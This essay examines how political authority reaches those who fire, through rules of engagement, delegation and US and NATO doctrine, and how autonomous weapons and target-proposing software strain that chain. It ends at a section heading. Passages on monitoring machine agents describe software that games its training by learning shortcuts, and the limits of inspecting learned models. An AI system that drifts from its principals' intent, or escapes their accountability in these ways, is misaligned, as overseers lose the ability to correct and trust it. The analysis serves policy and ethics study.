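# Political control and rules of engagement when machines take part in decisions to kill

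## How political authority reaches the person or machine that fires

A state's armed forces work on the principle that no member uses force on their own authority. The government decides whether to fight, for what purpose and within what limits. This power is called *political authority*, and each state's constitution determines who holds it. The government's decision then passes down the *chain of command*, the designated line of people who relay authority and orders from the political leadership to the unit that acts. Commanders turn the decision into *rules of engagement* (ROE), which are directives from competent authority on when, where, against whom and how forces may use force.

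At every step someone *delegates*, passing a limited power to decide or act to a subordinate while staying answerable for its use. For most of military history the last subordinate was a person with a weapon. Now it may be a munition that searches for a target by itself, or a person who approves targets that software has proposed. Whether the principle of delegation holds in those cases depends a good deal on the details of the older system, which soldiers and lawyers designed for people.

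### One decision on its way down

NATO's 2011 air campaign over Libya shows the steps by which political authority reaches a pilot. On 17 March the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1973, which allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya but ruled out a foreign occupation force. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), written by US military lawyers, cites the resolution as an example of a document that sets both a military mission and how much force may be used. The North Atlantic Council, in which all of NATO's member governments sit, then took on the operation. NATO's doctrine for peace support, *AJP-3.4.1*, includes the Council's power to intervene in crises beyond the alliance's borders. The mission passed to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and from him to a Canadian general, Charles Bouchard, at a headquarters in Naples. Bouchard's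 staff planned strikes within the operation's rules of engagement. A pilot who saw a vehicle on a road then had to decide whether those rules allowed an attack on it.

Before the pilot decided whether to fire, other people had decided why the aircraft was there, what counted as a target and which weapons it carried. The pilot's own decision was narrow but real. Limits set at the top also applied at every level below. Bouchard could not have obtained an occupying army through any amendment to his rules of engagement, even if he had wanted one.

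A superior chooses how far down the chain of command the final decision is made. *Engagement authority* is the power to approve an attack on a given kind of target, held at a stated level of command. A pilot may have the authority to approve an attack on a tank that is shelling a town, while a general keeps the authority to approve an attack on a building in a city.

### Who issues the rules

The United States starts from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Defense Secretary approves and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues. These rules govern US operations outside US territory until rescinded. The Department of Defense (2023) released the 2005 edition in response to a freedom-of-information request, with many of its classified parts blacked out. More specific orders for a region usually come from a combatant command, such as Central Command for the Middle East. According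 to Just Security, the officers who lead these commands report operationally only to the Defense Secretary and the President, and they base the orders they issue on the Standing Rules.

American rules of engagement are permissive by default. A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has reserved it or a specific restriction applies. Commanders adjust this baseline through numbered "supplemental measures". According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, the measures that only the President, the Defense Secretary or a combatant commander can grant mostly permit actions that would otherwise be off limits. Lower commanders can use supplemental measures only to add restrictions, and the Defense Secretary must be told of any restriction added. In 2005 the Secretary reserved some weighty decisions, such as stopping foreign ships at sea, and others that now seem minor, such as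 using email for psychological operations.

The companion rules for missions inside the United States reverse the default, requiring troops to get the Secretary's approval for any specific weapon or tactic that the rules do not already allow.

NATO has no government of its own, so its rules of engagement (ROE) depend on agreement among its member governments. The reference list in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) identifies the alliance's ROE document as MC 0362/2, a Military Committee paper that catalogues numbered rules. For each operation, the commander proposes a selection of these rules and the North Atlantic Council approves it. Members can still insist on their own interpretation. An older NATO targeting doctrine records one ally's reservation that forces in the alliance's war in Afghanistan could attack "terrorists" as adversaries only under the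 terms of rules 429a and 429b.

An allied pilot answers to both the alliance and her own government. US troops under a multinational commander, for example, follow the multinational rules of engagement for the mission only if the Defense Secretary has ordered it. They always keep their own right of self-defence. If the two sets of rules seem to conflict on that right, the troops refer the question up the American chain of command and follow American rules in the meantime.

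In Britain's parliamentary system, ministers exercise the Crown's formal power to send forces abroad, and no statute requires them to ask the House of Commons first. The government put the invasion of Iraq to a vote in March 2003 and stayed out of Syria after losing a vote in August 2013, but it bombed Syrian targets in April 2018 without a vote. The Ministry of Defence keeps a national compendium of ROE, and ministers approve the set, or "profile", that applies to an operation. Parliament does not write the ROE and controls them only indirectly, through its power to question ministers or bring the government down.

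States without their own system of rules of engagement can use the Sanremo *Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2009), which Commander Alan Cole of the Royal Navy and his co-authors prepared as a common reference for any nation's training or operations. American military lawyers recommend it for multinational exercises, where staffs go through the rules one at a time and chart where the partners agree and where they will interfere with each other.

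### What a set of rules contains

The basic division is between self-defence and carrying out the mission. Under the Department of Defense's Standing Rules, a unit commander always keeps the right and the obligation to defend the unit, whatever restrictions apply to the mission. The commander may, however, limit individual self-defence by members of the unit. Either a hostile act or hostile intent triggers the right to defend the unit. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated persons or property. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent use of force against them. The definitions also cover force, or the threat of force, used to obstruct the mission.

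Personnel at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts known to them at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate or instantaneous. The section on naval operations gives examples of behaviour that might reveal hostile intent, with the caveat that no list will settle every case. Once the right of self-defence applies, forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw if time allows. The defenders' response may be more intense than the attack, as long as its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what a decisive response requires.

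In *Should the best offense ever be a good defense*, Colonel Gary Corn argues that the self-defence rules in the American text rest on a mistaken foundation. He insists that service members act for the state when they use force, not as independent persons.

For the mission itself, a unit first needs to know whom or what it may attack. The strongest permission comes from declaring a force hostile. Troops may then attack its members on sight because of their status as members, without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. Only certain authorities can make the declaration, and the passage that identifies them is classified.

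Rules on area and time determine where and for how long a permission applies. A ship may have to stay at least a set distance from a coast, or a permission may lapse when a ceasefire begins.

Identification rules set how sure the shooter must be of what the target is. *Positive identification*, in the usual American formula, means reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful military target. The Standing Rules for air operations list ways to identify an unknown aircraft, among them visual recognition, radio contact, comparison with filed flight plans and analysis of its track. They also list ways the shooter could misjudge the aircraft, which may be carrying a defector, be lost or in distress, or have been hijacked. The strictness of the standard can matter more than any list of targets. After what may have been a mistaken strike on a building in Iran in 2026, The New York Times' *Pete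 Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* observed that the issue was not deliberate attacks on civilians but, if American forces had taken the building for a military facility, how strict or lax their identification rules had been.

Air defence units also operate under a *weapons control status*, which a commander can change with one word over the radio. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. An unidentified airliner is therefore in far more danger under "weapons free" than under "weapons tight".

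A *collateral damage threshold* is the level of expected civilian harm above which an attack needs approval from a higher level, or may not go ahead at all. It links the harm to civilians with the rank of whoever decides, which the rules otherwise treat separately. When the threshold is low, a strike that exceeds it may still go ahead if a more senior person takes responsibility for it.

### Changing the rules during an operation

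The Standing Rules include specimen messages, set in an imaginary border conflict between two American allies, Purple and Yellow. In the first, US Southern Command begins by stating the policy that Washington is urging both sides to stop and US forces must stay completely neutral. Two numbered measures follow. Measure 257 keeps US forces fifty nautical miles from both coasts. Under Measure 340, the forces are to warn American merchant ships and direct them away from the fighting.

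Then the border quietens, but a third country, Orange, looks ready to restart the trouble on Yellow's behalf. In a second message, the commander drops the fifty-mile limit, keeps the measure on merchant ships and adds two more, one to keep Orange's combatants in sight and one to warn them off if they intrude, using all means short of armed force. He makes these changes by selecting and cancelling measures from a catalogue rather than rewriting them. He attaches his reasons and sends copies to the Defense Secretary, the Chairman and the service chiefs.

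Requests for measures go up the chain of command. In another sample message, a task force commander worried about crime around his bases asks for measure 110, the use of riot control agents, including pepper spray. Combatant commanders control measures 100 to 199, so he writes to his own combatant command and copies in Washington. For a measure numbered below 100, his combatant commander would have to send the request through the Chairman to the Defense Secretary.

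Good staffs try not to send such messages in a hurry. The operations staff, assisted principally by a military lawyer, works on ROE while planning the operation. When planners rehearse a course of action on paper, they look for moments when a junior commander will need a power that a higher headquarters normally keeps, and they ask for it in advance. Once the operation starts, they have to keep checking that every unit is using the latest ROE.

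### Rules, law, orders and intent

ROE are separate from the *law of armed conflict*, also called international humanitarian law, which is the international law that governs the conduct of war and binds a force whatever its ROE are. ROE may be more restrictive than the law, but they may not permit anything it forbids. Governments add restrictions to avoid provoking an opponent, keep a host country friendly or influence world opinion, among other reasons. The people who write ROE must also turn legal principles into instructions that a nineteen-year-old can follow. Carswell, a former military lawyer who later worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that treaty and customary law does not translate easily into ROE.

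On 2 March 2026, at a briefing on the American operation in Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch replied the same day, in *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), that rules of engagement must always comply with the laws of war. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), another response, describes them as a formal control system that ties tactical decisions to strategy, law and the management of escalation.

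Hegseth had the authority to deliver only part of what he promised. As Defense Secretary he approves the Standing Rules, and how much tighter than the law American ROE should be is a political choice, but he cannot change the law itself. On 13 March he promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". The law forbids a commander to declare that no prisoners will be taken alive, and no secretary can authorise it through ROE. According to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026), lawmakers and legal experts asked whether Hegseth was in effect calling for war crimes. The memo in that headline came from the head of Central Command, who reminded his subordinate commanders of their duty to protect civilians. A spokesman called it a general reminder to the force.

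NATO allies have disagreed in writing about whether a soldier who keeps within the ROE also keeps within the law. *AJP-3.3*, the alliance's air doctrine, warned that conformity with the ROE in force does not guarantee that an action is lawful. The United States entered a reservation against that sentence as inconsistent with its own policy. The American position may reflect a practical worry that troops who cannot trust their rules will hesitate, which the Standing Rules stress the need to avoid. Still, NATO's sentence is hard to fault logically. American troops may attack a member of a declared hostile force on sight, but not one who is surrendering or is out of the fight because of wounds or sickness. Because the permission is general and written beforehand, an attack that seems to fall within it can still be unlawful in a particular case.

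Under *command responsibility*, commanders are also liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

An order directs a unit to do something, such as destroying the launchers in a valley by dawn. ROE set out what the unit may do while carrying out the order, and they can permit an attack without requiring one. *Commander's intent* is a commander's short statement of the purpose and desired result of an operation, and it guides subordinates when the orders no longer fit events. If the purpose is to stop missile fire on a port while peace talks continue, a good subordinate may let a legal, permitted target go because hitting it would wreck the talks. The Standing Rules require commanders to weigh the ROE together with the mission, the situation and the higher commander's intent, and to treat the ROE as a tool that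 never replaces sound judgment.

### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

The most widely cited categories for machines come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, and are based on who selects the target. The directive also contains the American policy standard that designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many states and campaign groups want to replace it with *meaningful human control*, a stricter standard under which people have real control over each use of force.

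A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The machine can find and track objects, rank them, time the shot and steer the warhead. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but a person can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

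Militaries have used weapons with autonomous functions for decades. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the think tank CNAS, begins its history with Fido, an American torpedo of 1943 that homed in on the sound of German submarines. Fido counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked the submarine. Patriot and Aegis, the American air and missile defence systems, have operator-supervised modes for raids with too many missiles for people to handle one at a time. CNAS distinguishes the two categories by whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon, as with a semi-autonomous weapon, or the target is selected after activation, as with an autonomous one.

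The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what "specific target group" means. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not, however precisely the software can recognise it. So if an operator has seen four launchers in a wood and sends munitions to attack those four, the weapon is semi-autonomous, but if the operator sends the same munitions to attack any launcher of that model within the wood, it is autonomous. The Pentagon also counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous based on tactics alone, provided that the crew uses them so that the intended target is probably the only one in view when the seeker switches on.

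*Decision-support systems* are software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve. They do not fire weapons. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace them to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Current versions learn patterns from data. One of the paper's examples, MetaConstellation from the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Models then pick out vehicles and structures, and the company claims that users can set rules that trigger automatic alerts. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software when it is not part of a weapon system, so a strike can count as fully human under the directive even if a program found the target and ranked it first.

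People disagree about how to apply these labels, and the disagreement sharpened in 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and proposes updating the definitions rather than replacing them. Wood and colleagues would go further and drop the word "AI" from the debate as far as possible, since an objection to target-ranking software may not apply to a drone that steers itself over the last stretch after jamming cuts its radio link. One oddity of the existing scheme is that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, although CNAS treats CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine that released a torpedo when it detected a submarine, as a clear case of an autonomous weapon.

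Political control depends less on whether a weapon is called autonomous or semi-autonomous than on what a person knew about the target when making the last decision and how much could change before the weapon struck. A semi-autonomous weapon can do badly on both counts if a tired operator approves a poor suggestion. The CAPTOR mine did tolerably well, even though nobody chose the individual submarine, because it ignored surface ships, no civilian traffic moved at the submarines' depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

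### An invented rules card

Staffs often summarise ROE in plain language on a card for the people who have to apply them. The card below is an invented example for a battery armed with *loitering munitions*, small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area until they find something to attack. In the example, the government has authorised the operation, and the competent authority has declared the enemy's missile force hostile.

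| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Target | Loitering munitions may attack missile launchers. |
| Area | Attack only inside the assigned box, 20 by 20 km. |
| Time | The permission lasts six hours. |
| Identification | Positively identify the target before any attack. |
| Protected sites | Strike nothing within 500 m of a listed protected site. |
| Civilian harm | Any expected civilian death needs approval one level up. |
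| Self-defence | Always allowed. |

Under the Pentagon's definitions, the card permits the use of an autonomous weapon, because "missile launchers" is a class of target and nobody has selected a particular launcher. If the battery commander first finds a launcher on a drone's video feed and then sends a munition to hit it, the attack is semi-autonomous, and the card permits that too.

The card bars the battery from attacking a launcher parked 300 m from a hospital, although the launcher may be a lawful target, depending on the expected harm. The battery also may not attack a launcher's crew if they are plainly surrendering, because the law forbids it even though no line on the card does. Under the rule on civilian harm, the battery commander holds engagement authority only for attacks in which no civilian death is expected, and the next commander up decides on all others.

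After the Gulf War of 1991, the Pentagon developed a weapon for nearly this job, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. It was designed to fly out as far as 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers, and destroy any object that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. The search box on the invented card is about two and a half times as large as the one this weapon was designed to cover.

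## Why no armed unit may act on its own authority

The Pentagon's leaders shelved the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System because they thought it too risky, and no missile battery could have overruled them by deciding that the risk was worth taking. Most people would accept that without asking for reasons. The reasons matter, though, when a machine selects the target. As an argument, the principle runs as follows:

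1. Killing in war is permissible only under public authority.
2. Public authority reaches a unit only by delegation, and within limits.
3. Whoever acts under delegated authority must be answerable to those who gave it.

So no unit or agent, human or machine, may use force outside the authority delegated to it.

The premises about public authority and delegation are enough to show that no armed unit may act on its own authority. The premise about answerability determines who or what can be given authority at all, so it matters most for machines.

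### Public authority

Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that a private person may not start a war because he can take his grievance to a court, whereas a ruler has no court above him. Modern law keeps part of this idea. A soldier's captors may hold him as a prisoner of war, but they may not try him for killing an enemy soldier within the law of armed conflict, as they could try a civilian for the same act.

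Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, gave a more practical reason, based on his view that war is a continuation of policy by other means. Each side has reason to outdo the other's violence, so fighting tends towards extremes unless something outside it sets a limit. Clausewitz thought the political purpose sets that limit, because it is worth only so much effort and suffering. A unit that picks its own purpose is no longer bound by the limit. In September 1931 officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a stretch of railway near Mukden, blamed Chinese troops and began a conquest of Manchuria that their government had never ordered. The cabinet in Tokyo tried to contain the fighting but failed, and it fell that December.

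The premise is too strong. Almost everyone accepts that a person may kill in self-defence without asking a government. The law also protects inhabitants of unoccupied territory who take up arms against an approaching invader before they have had time to organise, provided they carry their weapons openly and respect the laws of war. Colonel Corn's view that soldiers use the state's force even when they defend themselves would remove the self-defence exception only for soldiers.

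The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised a deeper objection in *Killing in War* (2009), arguing that soldiers on the unjust side of a war generally have no moral permission to kill soldiers on the just side, whatever their government has authorised. If he is right, public authority cannot by itself make a killing right, but it may still be necessary. This is because a soldier who is sure of his cause cannot see the negotiations or the other fronts, and only a government can end a war and bind every unit to the peace. The argument therefore requires only the narrower premise that, apart from self-defence and spontaneous resistance, members of organised forces need public authority to kill, as well as a good cause and lawful means.

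### Delegation and its limits

At 3.38 p.m. on 27 February 2026, Central Command received, through the Defense Secretary, President Trump's final order to attack Iran. General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, read it out at a briefing three days later: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck" (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). The attack began less than ten hours after the order arrived and struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The President can hardly have weighed each one. Each strike was an act of the American government only because officers at several levels had turned his order into narrower grants of authority.

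Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* quotes Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, as writing that up to nine subordinate levels of command may expand on the Standing Rules. The article compares the result to a Russian nesting doll, with the soldier's card inside his commander's rules, and those inside the rules of the next commander up.

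The President has kept a say in some attacks. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of American drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Seven decision-makers, including the President, had to approve each strike, and a single dissent stopped it. Hegseth says he prefers to leave such decisions to local commanders, but in a discussion published by the Reagan Foundation he recalled reserving for himself the decision on the first strike of the Caribbean campaign against alleged drug boats.

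Delegation requires limits, because a commander who could attack anyone, anywhere, for any purpose would hold the government's power to decide what the war was for.

### Holding the delegate to account

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) distinguishes two ways for civilians to control an army. Under subjective control, a party or class ties the officers to itself. Under objective control, which Huntington preferred, civilians let officers run military matters as an independent profession, and the officers in return obey and stay out of politics. Objective control relies on training, honour and professional pride, none of which a loitering munition has. On the other hand, a munition has no political ambitions, though the people who control it may have them.

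Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) relies less on character. It borrows the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal hires an agent who knows more about the job and may want something different. In Feaver's version, civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. Officers are "working" when they do what the civilians would want and "shirking" when they follow their own preferences. Shirking can take effort, as when an officer leaks plans or inflates the estimated cost of an operation he dislikes. Whether officers work depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', how likely the civilians are to catch them shirking, and what punishment they expect.

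Civilians monitor the military through audits, inspectors, journalists and rival services. Feaver also counted rules of engagement as a kind of monitoring, because superiors learn what is happening in the field from commanders' requests for extra powers. Punishments range from closer supervision to forced retirement and court martial.

Punishment is useless on a machine, because switching off one munition does not deter others the way a court martial warns other officers. Some kinds of monitoring, however, work better on machines than on people. Engineers can test a weapon's software thousands of times before anyone uses it. They can also record what its sensors received and rerun the software on the same data, which is impossible with a person. When engineers find a fault, they can correct every copy, although a mistake in the correction will also reach every copy.

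Inspection has limits too. An engineer can read targeting rules that programmers wrote by hand and work out why the weapon fired, but if the software learned from data, the engineer sees millions of numbers and mostly has to infer the reason from the weapon's behaviour. Tests cover only the situations the testers thought of. A munition that destroys itself leaves a record only if it transmitted one first.

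A machine can also produce something like shirking without any preferences of its own. If most of the launchers in a weapon's training pictures stood at the edge of a wood, the software may learn to recognize the edges of woods rather than launchers. It would then score well in training but badly in a desert. Its commander would face Feaver's gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent did, even though nobody had been disloyal.

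Testing, records and software changes therefore give people a good deal of control over a machine, but they do not make it answerable, because it still cannot give reasons to a superior and accept the consequences. States that discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations seem to have accepted this in 2019, when they adopted by consensus a guiding principle that calls for accountability through "a responsible chain of human command and control" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky, *Programmed to Obey*, 2025). On this view the machine holds no authority, and every shot it fires has to fall within the authority of the person who activated it. Who answers when it fires outside that authority is a separate problem.

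### When politicians loosen the rules

Politicians can remove limits on war, although Clausewitz expected policy to impose them. In February 2025 Hegseth signed a directive that gave Africa Command more freedom to order airstrikes and raids and widened the range of people it could target. A senior defence official told CBS News that the lighter approval process might weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. The administration also fired the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth said he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". That September he promised hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, an end to "overbearing" rules of engagement.

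Some of the resistance came from the military. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* describes Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, a Pentagon programme whose staff helped regional commands understand civilian life around their targets. In early 2025 Hegseth gave the top commanders the options of cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or closing the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, the least severe option, and two rejected all three. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

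Hegseth reduced the staff from just under 200 to around two dozen. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 people, but it had one when the war with Iran began. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early reports on the military's investigation, outdated intelligence was to blame. Democratic senators asked whether the staff cuts contributed, but nobody has yet shown publicly that they did.

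This case seems to count against the principle, because the generals wanted more restraint than their civilian superior and gave way. Feaver would call this "working", his term for doing what civilian superiors want, and he insists that civilians have a right to be wrong.

The principle settles who decides but does not guarantee a good decision. Its defenders can add that officers who are allowed to override the government to protect civilians could also override it to attack them. The American rule that lower commanders may only add restrictions is sensible for this reason, but it does not let a commander restore a programme the Secretary has cut.

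Other restraints on politicians have to come from the law, legislatures, courts and the press, and they work slowly. In April 2026, after Congress had asked questions about the deaths in Yemen and Iran, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 people, roughly what nine commanders had asked for a year earlier. In September the United States still sent no delegation to a multinational meeting on protecting civilians at NATO headquarters, although it had co-founded the effort (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

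Looser rules of engagement would take effect faster with machines than with soldiers. Years of training still influence soldiers after the rules change, and some will stay cautious whatever the new rules permit. A new setting in a munition's software can apply to the whole stock the same day. Hegseth has told Congress that the military will soon have a command dedicated to autonomous warfare. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argues in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that focusing solely on maximum lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians.

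### Governments with no right to rule

The principle makes public authority necessary for using force, but not sufficient. It is therefore compatible with the objection that nobody can delegate a power they do not have. If a junta has no right to govern, or a government no right to invade its neighbour, its orders cannot give a soldier the right to kill. But a bad government does not free each battalion to choose its own enemies. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary force Wagner turned on the country's military leadership, shot down several Russian aircraft and sent a column towards Moscow. Opponents of the Russian government had little reason to think that Wagner would use force more justly.

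The law of armed conflict deals with the problem by binding both sides to the same rules, whoever started the war and whether or not their cause is just. Shany and Shereshevsky explain that otherwise each side would declare the other's cause unjust and stop complying. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to be under a command responsible to a party to the conflict for their conduct. A resistance movement can meet this requirement, which applies even if the enemy does not recognise the party's government.

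Even a government without legitimacy needs soldiers willing to carry out its orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If the plotters had had a large enough force of machines, they would have needed to persuade far fewer people.

### Orders that soldiers must refuse

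Military law has never required complete obedience. Huntington, who valued obedience more than most, wrote that an officer ordered to commit genocide has a duty as a soldier to obey and a duty as a man to disobey. Under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, superior orders are no defence if the order was manifestly unlawful, and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always are.

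The word "manifestly" spares soldiers from checking every order for legal defects. The best-known explanation of the word comes from an Israeli court's ruling on the killings at Kafr Qasim in October 1956. Border police acting on orders shot dead dozens of villagers who were coming home from work after the start of a curfew they had not heard about. The court convicted several of the policemen and wrote that the illegality of such an order flies above it like a black flag. Officers in some neighbouring villages had received the same order and let the latecomers go home.

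The duty became a political dispute in the United States in November 2025, when Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democratic legislators published a video reminding service members of it. Hegseth censured Kelly and moved to reduce his retired rank and pay, but a federal judge blocked him in February 2026. The case concerns what a retired officer may say, not whether the duty exists. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) describes the precedent Hegseth relied on, *Parker v. Levy* (1974). In that case the Supreme Court cited the "fundamental necessity for obedience" and upheld the punishment of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Nina Pillard pointed out that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey a lawful order. Devan Cole's CNN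 report *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (2026) says that Judge Florence Pan called his message a textbook example taught at West Point and the Naval Academy.

A soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order is consistent with this principle. No government has the lawful power to order a massacre, so none can delegate that power, and a soldier who refuses stays within the authority he was given. American officers swear their oath to the Constitution, not to the President. *Takeaways from Secretary Hegseth's Quantico Meeting*, from the think tank CSIS, noted that the oath was unchanged after the meeting.

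Engineers can build a machine that withholds fire under listed conditions, such as the presence of a hospital within 500 metres. This is useful protection against mistakes, but much weaker against a criminal commander, who may control the list. At Kafr Qasim, the officers who saved lives did so by recognising that the order itself was a crime, which they could not have learned from any list.

### The freedom to hold fire

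Soldiers may also decline to carry out a lawful attack. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli scholars of international law, base their case against autonomous weapons on this freedom. They argue that its loss would matter even if such weapons obeyed the law as well as people do, or better.

One argument starts from the law, which permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. Soldiers can therefore choose not to fire, and sometimes do, whereas a machine fires whenever its conditions are met. If machines replaced soldiers, armies that now use part of the force the law allows might come to use all of it, all the time, against every legitimate target.

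Their best example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this and similar cases in *Just and Unjust Wars*.

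Other critics of autonomous weapons see in such stories the importance of compassion. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, warned that machines calibrated to use all the force the law allows would take lives that a human being might have spared. Shany and Shereshevsky give more weight to the freedom to choose, even on a whim. They argue that being able to refuse is part of how a soldier remains human in war, and that it gives the person targeted some hope of being spared. They conclude that a person should be able to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging a target.

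They concede that very large reductions in suffering could outweigh the value of choice. They also concede that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken their case, although they see few signs that any state plans to build one.

They do not extend the argument to decision-support systems, because a person who defers to software can still formally say no. This seems too generous. Orwell held his fire because of what he saw. An officer who approves coordinates can also refuse, but he may see nothing that would give him a reason to.

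Human discretion also leads to unlawful killing. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, argues that a fair comparison of soldiers and machines must count the times when a soldier shows no compassion and deliberately kills a civilian. Just Security summarises a New York Times investigation into the killing of detainees by American Special Forces in Afghanistan, where one battalion adopted the motto "We do bad things to bad people". A former officer told the newspaper that he felt righteous when he broke a rule. Another, Matthew Golsteyn, narrowly avoided a court martial over the killing of a suspected insurgent because Trump pardoned him. Hegseth, then a television host, had lobbied for the pardon.

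Nobody knows how the two kinds of case compare in number, because there is rarely any record of a soldier sparing an enemy as Orwell did. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in battle, but later historians could not find the records to support him.

Whether machines would use all the force the law permits also depends on how people set them up. A munition that followed the invented card would leave many lawful targets alone. That restraint would come from officers who had written the rules hours or days earlier and could not see the man with his trousers in his hands.

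Soldiers can be free to spare people without being free to kill outside the rules. The principle prohibits unauthorised force, but it allows a soldier to hold back from a shot that the rules permit but do not require. Pairing a weapon that cannot attack outside its assigned box with a person who can call off any attack inside it would keep the freedom to spare, which Shany and Shereshevsky value, and remove much of the freedom to kill outside the rules, which the Special Forces abused. This arrangement would need a working radio link, enough time for the person to act, and a picture clear enough to show details such as the trousers.

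## Authorising an attack before the machine has found its target

When nobody can call off an attack at the last moment, the authority for it has to come from somebody's earlier decision. Suppose a battery commander working under the invented card launches a loitering munition at six in the morning, and at half past ten it finds and destroys a missile launcher he had never heard of. Many officers and military lawyers would say that he still decided to attack it, and much of the official case for autonomous weapons depends on their being right.

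### The delegation thesis

Their view amounts to a *delegation thesis*: the commander decides, and the machine executes. Spelled out, it runs:

1. A person can decide on an attack without knowing the particular target, by settling what to attack, where, when and with which weapon.
2. The commander who activates an autonomous weapon settles all of this.
3. After activation, the weapon only compares what its sensors detect with the commander's description and strikes whatever fits.

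So the commander has decided on every attack the weapon makes.

People can clearly decide in advance. A householder who pays by direct debit has authorised next March's electricity bill without knowing the amount. Gunners have long fired at map squares where enemy infantry were reported to be gathering, and people accept that they decided to attack the men they hit. But the householder's permission has limits that he never wrote down. If the company charges him for the whole street's electricity, he can fairly say that he did not agree to that, even if the form he signed set no maximum.

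The commander may not settle everything when he authorises an attack on missile launchers, because the munition identifies them using a model of how launchers look to its camera. Engineers may have built that model years earlier from pictures he has never seen. What the munition identifies as a launcher can differ from what he means by one, most likely in conditions that nobody tested.

A munition that has to classify the shape under a camouflage net as a launcher or a timber lorry is doing something that would count as judgement in a soldier. "Executes" is therefore the wrong word for what the weapon does, though it would be right for a bullet. The commander decided that launchers should be destroyed, and the software classified this object as a launcher. If the software was wrong, the commander did not decide to attack a lorry, though he may well be to blame for the attack.

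A commander has therefore decided only on the attacks that fit his description as he meant it, provided he had good reason to expect the weapon to keep to that description. Almost everything depends on this condition, which some deployments meet far better than others.

### A missile, a patrol and a deployment with no end

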